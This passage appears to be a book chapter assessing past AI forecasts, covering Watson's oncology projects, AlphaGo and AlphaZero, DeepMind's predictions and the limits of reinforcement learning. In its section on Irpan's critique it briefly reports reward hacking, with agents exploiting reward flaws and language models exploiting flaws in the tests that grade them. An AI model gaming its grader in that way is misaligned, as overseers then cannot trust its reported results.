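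So human testing and approval alone took longer than the six years IBM had forecast for everything. They had also become about half a year slower, while computers had become thousands of times faster. Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly estimated in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010) that a drug took 13.5 years from the search for a compound to approval, including five and a half years before the first test in people. Even if better computers had eliminated those five and a half years, a drug would still have taken eight years.

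The verdict on the 1997 drug forecast is "not arrived". The simulations became possible about a decade later than IBM's two-year deadline implied, and chemists now use them routinely to study how a candidate drug binds to its target. But most of the time it takes to develop a drug still goes on trials, in which researchers recruit patients, wait to see whether they get better and check for harm.

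### How Watson answered a clue

By 2004 IBM was interested in patients' records as well as molecules. *IBM, Mayo Clinic Aim to Drive Medical Breakthroughs Using Blue Gene Supercomputer* (2004) announced that the company and the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had brought 4.4 million patient records into one system. They hoped software would make sense of doctors' free-text notes "in the same way a human would". Denis Cortese, the clinic's president, thought medicine could achieve more in the next ten years than in the previous hundred.

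Watson seemed to be the software for that job, because it could handle questions in ordinary English. In February 2011 it played Jeopardy! against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful contestants in the show's history, and finished with $77,147 to their $24,000 and $21,600. David Ferrucci, who led the project, and his colleagues explained the design in *Building Watson* (2010). The program worked in four stages:

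1. It parsed the clue to find out what was being asked for, such as a city, a person or a film.
2. It searched a large store of encyclopaedias, news articles and other texts, and drew up a list of possible answers, often more than a hundred.
3. It looked for evidence about each candidate. Many small programs scored different things, for instance whether the candidate was the right kind of thing, whether the dates fitted, and how closely a passage about it matched the wording of the clue.
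4. It combined the scores into a single estimate of the chance that each candidate was correct, ranked the candidates, and pressed the buzzer only if the best one was likely enough to be right.

Watson's best-known mistake illustrates these stages. In the category "U.S. Cities", one clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a hero of the Second World War and whose second largest is named after a battle. The answer was Chicago, but Watson said Toronto. It gave the category title little weight because titles in Jeopardy! are often a poor guide to the kind of answer wanted. Watson had staked just $947, and its confidence in the answer was only about 14 per cent. It would not have pressed the buzzer if the final round had not required an answer.

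In its last stage, Watson used learned weights to decide how much each kind of evidence should count, such as a matching date or a matching phrase. In *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA* (2012), David Gondek and colleagues at IBM described how they set these weights by supervised learning on about 25,000 old Jeopardy! questions. For each question, the program generated and scored candidate answers, compared them with the recorded answer, and adjusted the weights so that correct candidates ranked highest. This technique differed from Deep Blue's tree search and was more promising for medicine because it dealt with text and uncertainty.

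### Why cancer treatment is a different kind of question

The method depended on a supply of questions with known answers. Jeopardy! had been on television for decades, and every clue had one accepted answer, usually a short name. The IBM team found that about 95 per cent of the answers in a sample were titles of Wikipedia articles. The engineers could change a scoring program, run it on thousands of old clues and see the same day whether the change helped.

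Cancer treatment has no such answer sheet. Nobody can observe how a patient would have done on a different treatment. The result may take years to appear, and it depends on the patient's other illnesses, luck and how well the hospital carries out the plan. Two good specialists may recommend different treatments for the same person, and a new trial can overturn last year's recommendation. A treatment plan also isn't the title of an article that a search can find.

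IBM's first medical work avoided this difficulty. In *Watson: Beyond Jeopardy!* (2013), Ferrucci and colleagues adapted the system to Doctor's Dilemma, a quiz for trainee doctors in which the answer is usually the name of a disease. Although it was still a quiz, it was a fair test of whether the method worked on medical text, and the system improved with training.

The day after the last Jeopardy! programme, IBM and the speech-recognition company Nuance announced a joint medical project and said they expected to have products on sale in 18 to 24 months.

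### MD Anderson

The most expensive early project was the Oncology Expert Advisor at the University of Texas's MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. It began in 2012 under Lynda Chin, a cancer researcher there. The system was meant to read the records of patients with leukaemia, and later lung cancer, suggest care and match patients with clinical trials. IBM's support ended in 2016, and ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017) reported in February that the project was on hold indefinitely.

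University auditors found that the hospital had spent $62.1 million. According to a press report on MacSurfer, about $39 million went to IBM and nearly $23 million to the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers to write a business plan for the resulting products. Most of the agreements had not gone through competitive bidding, and some lacked proper authorisation. The hospital never used the system with patients.

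The auditors examined contracts and warned readers not to take their report as an opinion on the science or on what the software could do, although people often cite it as proof that Watson didn't work. The clearest technical problem they identified was a lack of integration, which would have made even an excellent program useless. MD Anderson had changed to a new patient records system and nobody had updated the adviser to work with it, so it could not use current data, as OPEN MINDS's *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM* explained.

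IBM told Forbes that the research project had been a success and that the hospital could probably have put the system into use if it had chosen to. The university was still pursuing the idea. A spokeswoman told Xconomy, for *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, that the university was inviting new partners to use "cognitive computing", IBM's term for Watson's kind of software, in its work on cancer, and that previous partners could apply.

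### Watson for Oncology

IBM developed a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold it around the world. A doctor entered the details of a case, and the program sorted possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", with supporting articles.

Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT investigated Watson for Oncology in September 2017. They found that its recommendations came largely from the judgement of Sloan Kettering's doctors, who had trained it by hand, though IBM's advertising had encouraged people to think it drew its own conclusions from the medical literature. Doctors abroad complained that the advice suited American patients, drugs and insurance. IBM had published no study showing that patients did better when their doctors used the program. The reporters also found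 hospitals that valued it, including in Mongolia, where general doctors with little training in cancer followed its advice almost every time.

In July 2018 the same reporters obtained internal IBM presentations from the previous year, which described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one case, a lung cancer patient was already bleeding severely, and the program suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. The patient was hypothetical, and neither the documents nor the hospital reported harm to a real patient. According to the presentations, the errors came from the program's training. Engineers and doctors had trained it on made-up cases instead of real patients' histories. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and only one or two specialists had supplied the recommendations for each cancer type.

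This was partly a failure of data. More real cases, from hospitals in several countries, would have made a better product, but they would only have taught the program to copy more doctors more accurately. Nobody had a large set of cases labelled with the treatment that would have worked best, so the part of Watson that had learned so well from old quiz clues had no equivalent data to learn from.

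### Agreement with doctors

Most published research on Watson for Oncology measured how often it agreed with doctors. The best-known study, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2018), covered 638 breast cancer cases at the Manipal hospital in Bengaluru, India. S. P. Somashekhar and colleagues, some of them IBM employees, compared the program's advice with the decisions of the hospital's tumour board, a panel of specialists who discuss each case together. They counted a case as agreement if the board's choice was in either of the program's top two groups of treatments, which it was in 93 per cent of cases.

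Two features of the study's design make this figure look better than it is. The board had made its original decisions between 2014 and 2016, and treatments had changed by the time the program gave its advice in 2016, so the researchers had good reason to ask the board to look again. But it reviewed only the cases where the two differed, so the review could raise the figure but not lower it. Agreement rose from 73 to 93 per cent, although the board did not see the program's answers. The researchers also counted "for consideration" as agreement, which meant the program could match the board even when it recommended a different treatment.

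Results elsewhere varied widely. Na Zhou and colleagues (2019) compared the program's advice with doctors' decisions for 362 patients in China. Agreement was 96 per cent for ovarian cancer but only 12 per cent for stomach cancer. Stomach cancer is much more common in China than in the United States, and Chinese doctors often treat it with different drugs. The low agreement shows that the program, which was trained in New York, had learned how doctors there treated patients, but it does not prove that the advice was bad.

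A program that always agreed with the tumour board might help a hospital that has no board, but it would add little to one that does. When the program and the board disagree, an agreement study cannot show which was right. Only a trial comparing patients' health with and without the program could show whether it benefits them.

### IBM's defence and the sale

IBM answered the STAT reports by saying it had improved the software in response to doctors' comments and new evidence. John Kelly, a senior executive, published a longer defence in August 2018, rejecting the suggestion that Watson had brought patients no benefit.

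The company's best evidence came from a related product that matched patients with clinical trials. After the Mayo Clinic introduced it, enrolment in drug trials for breast cancer rose 80 per cent, from 3.5 patients a month to 6.3. The clinic had also assigned staff to screen patients at the same time, so the software may account for only part of the increase. Watson's better performance here is unsurprising, because matching patients with trials is much more like a quiz than choosing a treatment is. A trial has written conditions for entry, such as age, stage of disease and earlier treatment, and a person can check whether a patient meets them.

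The forecast that Watson would soon advise doctors came partly true. Hospitals in several countries could buy a program that recommended cancer treatments, but no trial showed that it improved patients' health. Better contracts and an up-to-date link to the records might have saved the project in Houston, and more modest advertising would have spared IBM some of the embarrassment, but none of these changes would have shown whether the program helped patients.

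In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1 billion. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying health companies, and much of what it sold had come from them, including a database of insurance claims, a drug reference guide and medical imaging software. The new owners renamed the business Merative.

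## AlphaGo and the forecasts of 2016 and 2017

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, set off a second round of forecasts while IBM was still selling Watson to hospitals. In January 2016 DeepMind announced that the program had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. It beat Lee Sedol that March and Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in May 2017. Deep Blue's builders had set most of its chess knowledge by hand, whereas AlphaGo had learned most of its Go from examples and practice. AlphaGo's developers argued that the same kind of learning could work on other hard problems.

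### How AlphaGo chose a move

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) estimates that a typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. Go therefore has roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible lines of play. Deep Blue had relied on a formula to score positions, but nobody had managed to write a good one for Go. AlphaGo used neural networks instead, one to estimate who was winning and another to narrow the choice of moves.

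The policy network assigned a probability to each legal move in a board position. DeepMind first trained it by supervised learning on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an internet Go server. On positions not used in training, the network's first choice matched the human player's move 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier program. The team also trained a much simpler version that matched the human move only 24 per cent of the time but chose a move in two millionths of a second, fast enough to play games to the end during a search.

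The team next used reinforcement learning to train a copy of the policy network to win games rather than predict human moves. The copy played more than a million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. This took one day on 50 graphics processors, chips that are good at running neural networks. The improved network beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games. Without looking ahead, it won 85 per cent of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program.

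The value network estimated who would win from a given position. The team first trained it on the human games, but successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games instead of learning to judge positions. Its average error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind therefore had the program play 30 million games against itself and took a single position from each. The errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 on games it had seen and 0.234 on new ones. The server's human players had supplied 160,000 games, far too few to use only one position from each, but the program could generate the rest because the rules of Go act as an exact simulator.

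During a match, AlphaGo combined its networks using Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising lines of play and scores them by sampling or by a learned estimate. The program ran many simulations from the current position. In each one, it followed the best-looking moves for both sides until it reached a position it had not yet examined. The value network scored that position, the fast policy played the game out from there to a win or a loss, and the program averaged the two results. It then used this figure to update its record of every move along the path. When time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often, because a few outliers affect that count less than they affect a move's average score.

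At each step of a simulation, the program picked the move with the highest value of:

Q + c × P × √T ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and T is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. The constant c, which DeepMind set at 5, controls how much the program explores. The second part of the sum favours moves with a high probability from the policy network, and it shrinks as the search tries them.

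Suppose there are only two moves. The policy network prefers A, and after 25 simulations A also has the better average:

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from the policy network (P) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Times tried (N) | 21 | 4 |
| Average result (Q) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Exploration bonus | 5 × 0.8 × 5 ÷ 22 = 0.91 | 5 × 0.2 × 5 ÷ 5 = 1.00 |
| Total | 1.01 | 1.05 |

The program tries B next because it has tried B so few times. If the value network scores the new position at 0.6 and the quick play-out ends in a win, the result is 0.8. B's average rises to 0.20 and its total stays at 1.05, just above A's new total of 1.03, so the program tries B again. If instead the value network gives 0.1 and the play-out ends in a loss, the result is −0.45, B's total drops to 0.80, and the program goes back to A.

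Silver and colleagues tested how much each part of AlphaGo contributed, using Elo ratings, a scale on which a player 230 points ahead wins about 79 per cent of games. The full program, running on one machine, scored 2,890. Without the value network it scored 2,416, and without play-outs 2,177. The policy network alone, with no search, scored 1,517, so AlphaGo still depended on search, though learning had greatly improved it.

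They also found that the policy network trained on human games worked better inside the search than the stronger one improved by self-play. They thought this was because people consider a variety of good moves, while self-play had taught the network to settle on one. The program that beat Fan Hui therefore still took its move suggestions from the network trained on human games, and self-play mainly improved its judgement of positions. The networks also received some hand-coded facts about Go, such as whether a move would capture stones in a ladder, a sequence that chases them across the board.

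The methods behind AlphaGo were more likely than Deep Blue's to be useful outside their game. AlphaGo's trained networks could only play Go, but supervised learning, self-play and Monte Carlo tree search do not depend on Go the way Deep Blue's chips depended on chess. Silver and colleagues noted that Monte Carlo tree search, a breakthrough in computer Go about ten years earlier, had already led to advances in planning and scheduling. They thought AlphaGo gave hope of human-level performance in "other seemingly intractable artificial intelligence domains".

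### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In October 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, which described AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that needed no human games. It started with only the rules and played random moves at first. It used no hand-coded Go features or quick play-outs, and a single network both suggested moves and predicted the winner.

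The main change was to put the search inside the training. In every position of a practice game, the program ran 1,600 simulations, and the number of times it tried each move gave a new set of probabilities, usually better than the network's own. Training then adjusted the network to reduce this error:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here v is the result the network predicted and z is the actual result. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won (z = 1), the first part is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second part compares the network's move probabilities (p) with those from the search (π), and is smallest when they match. If the search gave two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the network gave them 0.4 and 0.6, this part would be 0.79. It would fall to 0.61 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. A further small term discourages extreme settings in the network. The improved network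 then guided a stronger search, which produced better games for the next round of training.

After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It ran on four TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, while the older version had used 48. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quoted the computer scientist Satinder Singh as concluding that programs based on reinforcement learning can do much better than those that rely on human expertise.

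Removing human knowledge contributed less to the program's strength than the score suggests. DeepMind had also built AlphaGo Master, which used the same network design, training algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept the hand-coded features. Master was rated 4,858, compared with 3,739 for the program that beat Lee and 5,185 for a larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. Master therefore achieved more than three quarters of the improvement while still using human data. Some of that improvement came from a better type of network, borrowed from image recognition.

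The change mattered for the forecasts because expert records are often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, as Silver and colleagues observed. Watson had run into this problem with cancer treatment. AlphaGo Zero learned without such records, but it needed perfect knowledge of the rules to work out what followed from each move and to score finished games. Silver and colleagues acknowledged in the same paper that the approach applied most directly to games in which nothing is hidden and one player's gain is the other's loss.

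Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Go suits this kind of network unusually well because its rules are the same everywhere on the board and a position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value. Chess lacks these symmetries and can end in a draw. The resulting program, AlphaZero, dropped the steps that relied on symmetry and used almost identical settings for all three games.

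In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It won 90 of 100 against Elmo, the champion shogi program, and lost eight. In chess, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 TPUs to generate practice games, work that would have taken a single chip more than two years.

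AlphaZero used one algorithm to beat the best chess and shogi programs, without the decades of hand-made refinements those programs contained. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, calls it the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. Only the training method was general, however. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that beat Stockfish could not play Go. AlphaZero was good evidence that the method would work on other two-player board games with exact rules, but much weaker evidence about chemistry or medicine, which are far less like Go than chess is.

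### What DeepMind forecast

The first forecast came with the announcement of AlphaGo on 27 January 2016. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, a post on Google's research blog, called their methods general purpose and wrote that "our hope is that one day they could be extended" to pressing problems, "from climate modelling to complex disease analysis". David Silver led the AlphaGo team, and Demis Hassabis was DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive. They were confident about the method but gave no date, so nobody could prove the forecast wrong.

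Hassabis was more specific about uses when talking to reporters. In an NPR report carried that day by GBH, an American public broadcaster, he hoped the program could "quickly learn many other tasks", from recommending restaurants to diagnosing medical images. The reporter added that for now it could only play Go, and quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who said AI had a long history of extravagant claims and fairly narrow programs. According to the World Economic Forum's *Man vs machine* (2016), the developers' list of uses included better phone assistants, medical diagnosis and, eventually, working with human scientists.

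The fullest set of forecasts comes from an interview Demis Hassabis gave The Verge in March 2016, the morning after AlphaGo's first win against Lee. In *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, Byford asked him about healthcare, phone assistants and robots, the three main uses Hassabis had named that week.

Hassabis said it was "early days" for AI in healthcare. He expected this kind of AI to diagnose conditions from medical images, and perhaps to track people's vital signs over time and help them live more healthily, a task he thought would suit reinforcement learning. DeepMind had just announced a partnership with Britain's National Health Service (NHS), but he said it would start by giving staff better software and add machine learning later. He distinguished DeepMind's approach from Watson, which he thought was more like an expert system, a program built on rules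 taken from human specialists.

The only forecast with numbers was for phone assistants. Hassabis complained that existing assistants were useless once a user strayed from their pre-programmed templates, and he wanted ones that learned. He expected people to start noticing a difference "in the next two to three years", though it would be "quite subtle to begin with", and thought "a big step change in capabilities" was "four to five, five-plus years away". Counting from the interview, that put the subtle changes in 2018 or 2019 and the step change in 2020, 2021 or later. When Byford asked how AlphaGo's training would apply to something as varied as phone use, Hassabis replied that there was plenty of data to learn from. Plentiful data is a reason to expect supervised learning to work, and that reason does not depend on self-play or tree search.

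Hassabis was less committed to robotics. He thought machines that cleaned houses or cared for elderly people would be extremely useful, and that they would have to learn because every home is different and changes from day to day. But he said DeepMind had not thought much about the most immediate uses, and that he personally did not think much about robotics. He was more excited about science. He wanted AI research assistants that would do "a lot of the drudgery work", find interesting articles and detect structure in large amounts of data, and he thought it would be "cool if one day an AI was involved in finding a new particle".

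Hassabis also said that DeepMind would try within a few months to train AlphaGo from self-play alone. He thought this would work but would not make the program stronger. AlphaGo Zero appeared 19 months later and was much stronger, though largely because of other improvements.

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised commentators. In a post on Google's blog after the match, DeepMind put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. The company saw "huge potential" for similar technology to find solutions that people miss in other fields, and mentioned climate change and disease diagnosis. But it cautioned that "we're still a long way" from a machine that can learn the full range of human intellectual tasks. IBM had likewise forecast wider uses for Deep Blue's methods while denying that the machine had general ability.

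In *DeepMind's work in 2016*, published on 3 January, Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg (2017) reported that "AlphaGo-like techniques" had improved the energy efficiency of Google's data centres by 15 per cent through better control of cooling. They expected large benefits "if it proves possible to scale these kinds of techniques up" to other industrial systems. They were also working with two NHS hospital groups to explore how to make diagnosis and treatment more efficient. They again said they were a long way from anything people would call intelligence.

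The most ambitious list of applications came at the end of the match against Ke. On 24 May 2017 Hassabis told reporters in the Chinese town of Wuzhen that the techniques could help especially with drug discovery and material design, but he did not elaborate on the company's plans, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why Google's DeepMind developed Go-playing AI*. Three days later, Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced in *AlphaGo's next move* that the program would retire from competition and its research team would develop general algorithms that "could one day help scientists" to cure more diseases, cut energy use sharply or invent "revolutionary new materials". They wrote that the breakthroughs could be remarkable if AI systems proved able to find significant new knowledge in these fields too.

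AlphaGo Zero made Hassabis more confident about the method. Nextgov's *DeepMind Has a Bigger Plan for Its Newest Go-Playing AI* (2017), first published by Quartz, said that DeepMind believed the algorithm could handle a wide variety of problems with minor modifications. Without giving dates, Hassabis listed "drug discovery, proteins, quantum chemistry, material design" and imagined finding a room-temperature superconductor, which would carry electricity without loss and need no cooling.

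Tim Salimans, a researcher at OpenAI, told the same reporter that the algorithm was "certainly not general enough to directly apply to these other problems", but that it was reasonable to see it as a first step towards solving them. Dreyfus's objection that a first step may lead somewhere else applies here. Quartz's *DeepMind wants to find the next miracle material* pointed out that a search for materials would need a realistic simulator and a number for the program to maximise.

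By December DeepMind was again describing its prospects in general terms. In its review of the year, DeepMind (2017) saw "amazing potential for real-world impact in health and energy".

### How the press enlarged the forecasts

Reporters and commentators often repeated DeepMind's list of uses without its hedges. *AlphaGo's next move* had said that algorithms developed by the team "could one day help" scientists. Slashdot's *Google Go-Playing A.I. Retires To Focus On Energy Conservation And Medicine* quoted a summary from the technology site Engadget, which said the team would now create algorithms "to help scientists find elusive cures for diseases". The Slashdot headline attributed the new work to the Go program itself, much as reporters in 1997 had credited Deep Blue with jobs done by other IBM computers. When AlphaGo Zero appeared, The Japan Times (2017) ran a headline about DeepMind's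 AI setting its sights on drug discovery.

Some claims about AlphaGo's method also went further than DeepMind's own. DeepMind had hoped to extend its methods to complex problems well beyond games. *Where does AlphaGo go?* (2016), a news item about a research paper, stated that AlphaGo and similar programs already had the "computational architecture to handle complex problems that lie well beyond the game table".

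Geoff Goodhill, a neuroscientist at the University of Queensland, was more careful in Robohub's *No more playing games* (2017). He wrote that many real problems are messier than Go and offer less opportunity for anything like self-play, and gave self-driving cars as an example. The nearest use he suggested was optimising controlled industrial processes. He still concluded that DeepMind's "bold claims seem likely to be realised", provided that a computer could accurately simulate the possibilities, which was most of the difficulty in curing diseases.

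### South Korea's trillion won

The match against Lee had its largest political effect in South Korea, where it took place. *New Scientist* described a nation in shock, and one South Korean newspaper ran a headline about the "horrifying evolution" of artificial intelligence. On 17 March 2016, two days after the last game, President Park Geun-hye hastily called a meeting of officials and experts. The Korea Herald's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* reported that she described AlphaGo as a wake-up call about the importance of emerging technologies and asked for faster innovation to create new industries and jobs. The government announced the same day that it would spend 1 trillion won, about $840 million, on AI by 2020.

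The plan included a research centre that the science ministry called a "pivot" for the country's work on AI. According to Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea*, Samsung, LG Electronics, SKT, KT, Naver and Hyundai Motor agreed to take part and invest about 3 billion won each. Their combined investment of about 18 billion won was less than 2 per cent of the sum the government had announced. The companies would set up the centre, and the ministry promised to support its main research projects, according to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*.

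South Korea based its decision on a different inference from DeepMind's, that AI would soon matter to industry and the country had to hurry. A Go match is poor evidence for either claim, but the plan could succeed even if self-play never worked outside games, because money for researchers and laboratories can go to any technique. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, told the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* in 2017 that the country had invested little in AI before the match, and that doing so had since become "a popular government catchphrase". He thought it was already well behind other countries. Kim Yeoung-hwan, a professor of computing at the Korean university KAIST, saw a gap between press reports and the real technology, but was glad that government, business and the media had begun to see AI's importance.

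South Korea's interest in AI outlasted the news coverage of AlphaGo. In May 2018, the science ministry announced 2.2 trillion won for AI research and infrastructure, aiming to make the country a leader in AI by 2022, according to OpenGov Asia. A later study of South Korean science policy by the Japan Science and Technology Agency still referred to the "AlphaGo shock".

### The forecasts by area

Of the forecasts made in 2016 and 2017, only those about phone assistants came with a number of years.

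| Area | Forecast | Speaker and source | Date | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Complex disease analysis | Silver and Hassabis | 27 January 2016 | None ("one day") |
| Medicine | Diagnosis from medical images | Hassabis, in GBH | 27 January 2016 | None ("quickly") |
| Medicine | Image diagnosis, tracking of vital signs, healthier lifestyles | Hassabis, in Byford | March 2016 | None |
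| Medicine | New cures for diseases | Hassabis and Silver | 27 May 2017 | None ("one day") |
| Medicine | Drug discovery | Hassabis, in Nextgov | October 2017 | None |
| Phone assistants | Subtle improvements | Hassabis, in Byford | March 2016 | Two to three years |
| Phone assistants | A step change in capabilities | Hassabis, in Byford | March 2016 | Four to five years or more |
| Robots | Learning robots for housework and care of the elderly | Hassabis, in Byford | March 2016 | None |
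| Climate | Climate modelling | Silver and Hassabis | 27 January 2016 | None ("one day") |
| Energy | Data-centre cooling methods extended to other industrial systems | Hassabis and colleagues | 3 January 2017 | None ("if it proves possible") |
| Energy | Dramatically lower energy consumption | Hassabis and Silver | 27 May 2017 | None ("one day") |
| Industry | Optimisation in controlled industrial settings | Goodhill, in Robohub | 8 June 2017 | "Fairly immediately" |
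| Science | AI research assistants | Hassabis, in Byford | March 2016 | None |
| Science | AI involved in finding a new particle | Hassabis, in Byford | March 2016 | None ("one day") |
| Science | Revolutionary new materials | Hassabis and Silver | 27 May 2017 | None ("one day") |
| Science | Proteins, quantum chemistry and material design, perhaps a room-temperature superconductor | Hassabis, in Nextgov | October 2017 | None |

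## Why the methods did not simply carry over

AlphaZero's training method carried over from Go to chess and shogi, but it only works on tasks with certain features. Most of the work that the 2016 and 2017 forecasts covered lacks several of these features.

### What Go provides

The method behind AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero has five requirements:

- known rules, so that the program can compute the result of any action
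- a full view of the situation
- a limited set of actions
- an exact final score
- almost unlimited practice at low cost

In *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw*, a 2018 article in The Gradient, the Stanford graduate student Andrey Kurenkov wrote that Go involves no chance and that the board does not change while the players think. He thought Go might be the hardest of the easy problems, since its only difficulty is the number of possible moves.

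Suppose a hospital wants a program to choose drugs and doses for the patients on a ward. A Go program can compute which stones a move captures, but the hospital's program cannot compute how a patient will respond to a treatment, and two patients with identical readings may react differently. It would also lack some relevant information, because an infection can spread before any test detects it. Engineers could limit the program to a short list of drugs and doses, but the best treatment might not be on it. Scoring the results is also difficult. Survival is easy to record, but it may depend on events weeks after the decision, and patients also care about pain and disability, so someone would have to decide how much each of these counts.

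A robot arm that unpacks boxes comes closer to meeting the requirements. Engineers know the laws of motion, though it is hard to simulate exactly how a soft bag will slip or crumple. The arm's cameras cannot show what is under an object or how heavy it is. Each joint can move at any speed within its range, so the possible movements don't form a list like the legal moves in Go. The score is the easiest part, since a sensor can often detect whether an object has reached the right place.

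The amount of practice required is a serious obstacle in both robotics and medicine. If one robot arm took a minute over each attempt, it would need more than nine years of nonstop operation to match AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million practice games. A company could cut that to 34 days by using 100 arms, but a hospital can't multiply its patients in the same way. A ward with 30 beds, where each patient stays five days, treats about 2,190 people a year and would need more than 2,200 years to reach 4.9 million. The hospital also could not let the program start by choosing treatments at random, as AlphaGo Zero did with its moves.

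These figures understate the difficulty because they leave out the 1,600 simulations AlphaGo Zero ran for every move. A robot arm cannot try 1,600 grips before each movement, putting everything back exactly as it was after each try.

A program that cannot search in this way may have to learn from the final result alone, by identifying which of its many actions led to it. The same contrast came up when Eric Jang explained AlphaGo on the Dwarkesh Podcast. A language model may write more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before it gets a reward, and simple reinforcement learning has to identify which of them contributed to it.

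### Brooks on performance and competence

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, argued that people make mistakes when they judge machines as they judge one another. A visitor who gets clear directions from a stranger in a foreign city can reasonably ask the same person how to pay on the bus, but a machine that performs one task well may lack the wider competence a person would have.

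Brooks (2017) gave the example of software that could correctly label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in the park". A person who could do that could also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far someone can throw one, and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The software could not answer any of these questions. Brooks had made the general argument before AlphaGo, in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015). In 2017 he applied it to board games, writing that a good human player can adapt to a small change in the rules but AlphaGo and Deep Blue could not.

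Brooks's examples are now out of date. Current AI models can answer all the Frisbee questions about the photograph. He also wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, and models now write long programs. But they acquired these abilities from training on an enormous range of text, images and code. Brooks's main point still holds, because a win by a program trained only on Go is no evidence that it can do anything else.

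Wladawsky-Berger (2025) applied the same warning to newer AI and quoted Brooks's view that the world was not about to eliminate coding as a job or replace scientists with AI programs. Brooks's view is a forecast about timing, and the difference between performance and competence is not enough to settle whether it is right.

### Irpan on data and rewards

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018), Alex Irpan, who worked on robotics at Google, examined deep reinforcement learning, which is reinforcement learning with large neural networks. He wrote that when people asked him whether it could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought he was right at least 70 per cent of the time.

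Irpan's first complaint was that deep reinforcement learning needs too much data. Researchers often test the method on 57 old Atari video games. The best program he cited needed 18 million frames of a game, about 83 hours of play, before its median score across the games matched a human's. Most people learn such a game in a few minutes. The previous best program needed 70 million frames, and the one that made this research famous in 2015 did not reach the human level even after 200 million.

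Training was also unreliable. Irpan ran the same program ten times on the simple task of balancing a simulated pendulum, changing only the random numbers it started from. Three runs failed. He quoted a comment Andrej Karpathy wrote while at OpenAI, that supervised learning "wants to work" but reinforcement learning "must be forced to work".

Irpan's second complaint was about rewards. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one. They rewarded the arm according to the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to tip the block over, which raised that face without lifting the block. In a boat-racing game, a program earned points for passing checkpoints and collecting bonuses, and it learned to score more by collecting bonuses than it would have by finishing the race.

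The obvious remedy is to reward only completion of the whole task, but an untrained system may never complete it by chance and so has nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore add smaller rewards for progress, each of which gives the system another way to earn points without doing the job. Go mostly avoids this dilemma because winning is exactly what the designers want, and every game of self-play produces a winner, even when both sides play badly.

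Irpan also pointed out that standard Monte Carlo tree search, with no learning, easily outscored the famous Atari program when it could use the game software to test moves in advance. He acknowledged that the comparison was unfair, since the learning program could not look ahead. But anyone who has an accurate simulator and only wants a good result has reason to try search before a long period of training.

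Both complaints still apply in 2026 to a program that must learn a physical task from nothing. The problem with rewards also affects language models trained by reinforcement learning, which learn to exploit flaws in the tests that grade them. But reinforcement learning now has more practical uses than in 2018, when Irpan could find only two in real products, both at Google. One was saving energy in data centres and the other was designing image-recognition networks. Reinforcement learning has since become a standard part of training language models. Irpan had considered a similar approach plausible, in which programs would learn from examples first and use reinforcement learning only for fine-tuning, with rewards based on human ratings.

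### What happens when the game changes

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained the backgammon program TD-Gammon by having it play against itself, and it came close to matching the best human players. Similar training worked much less well for chess and Go.

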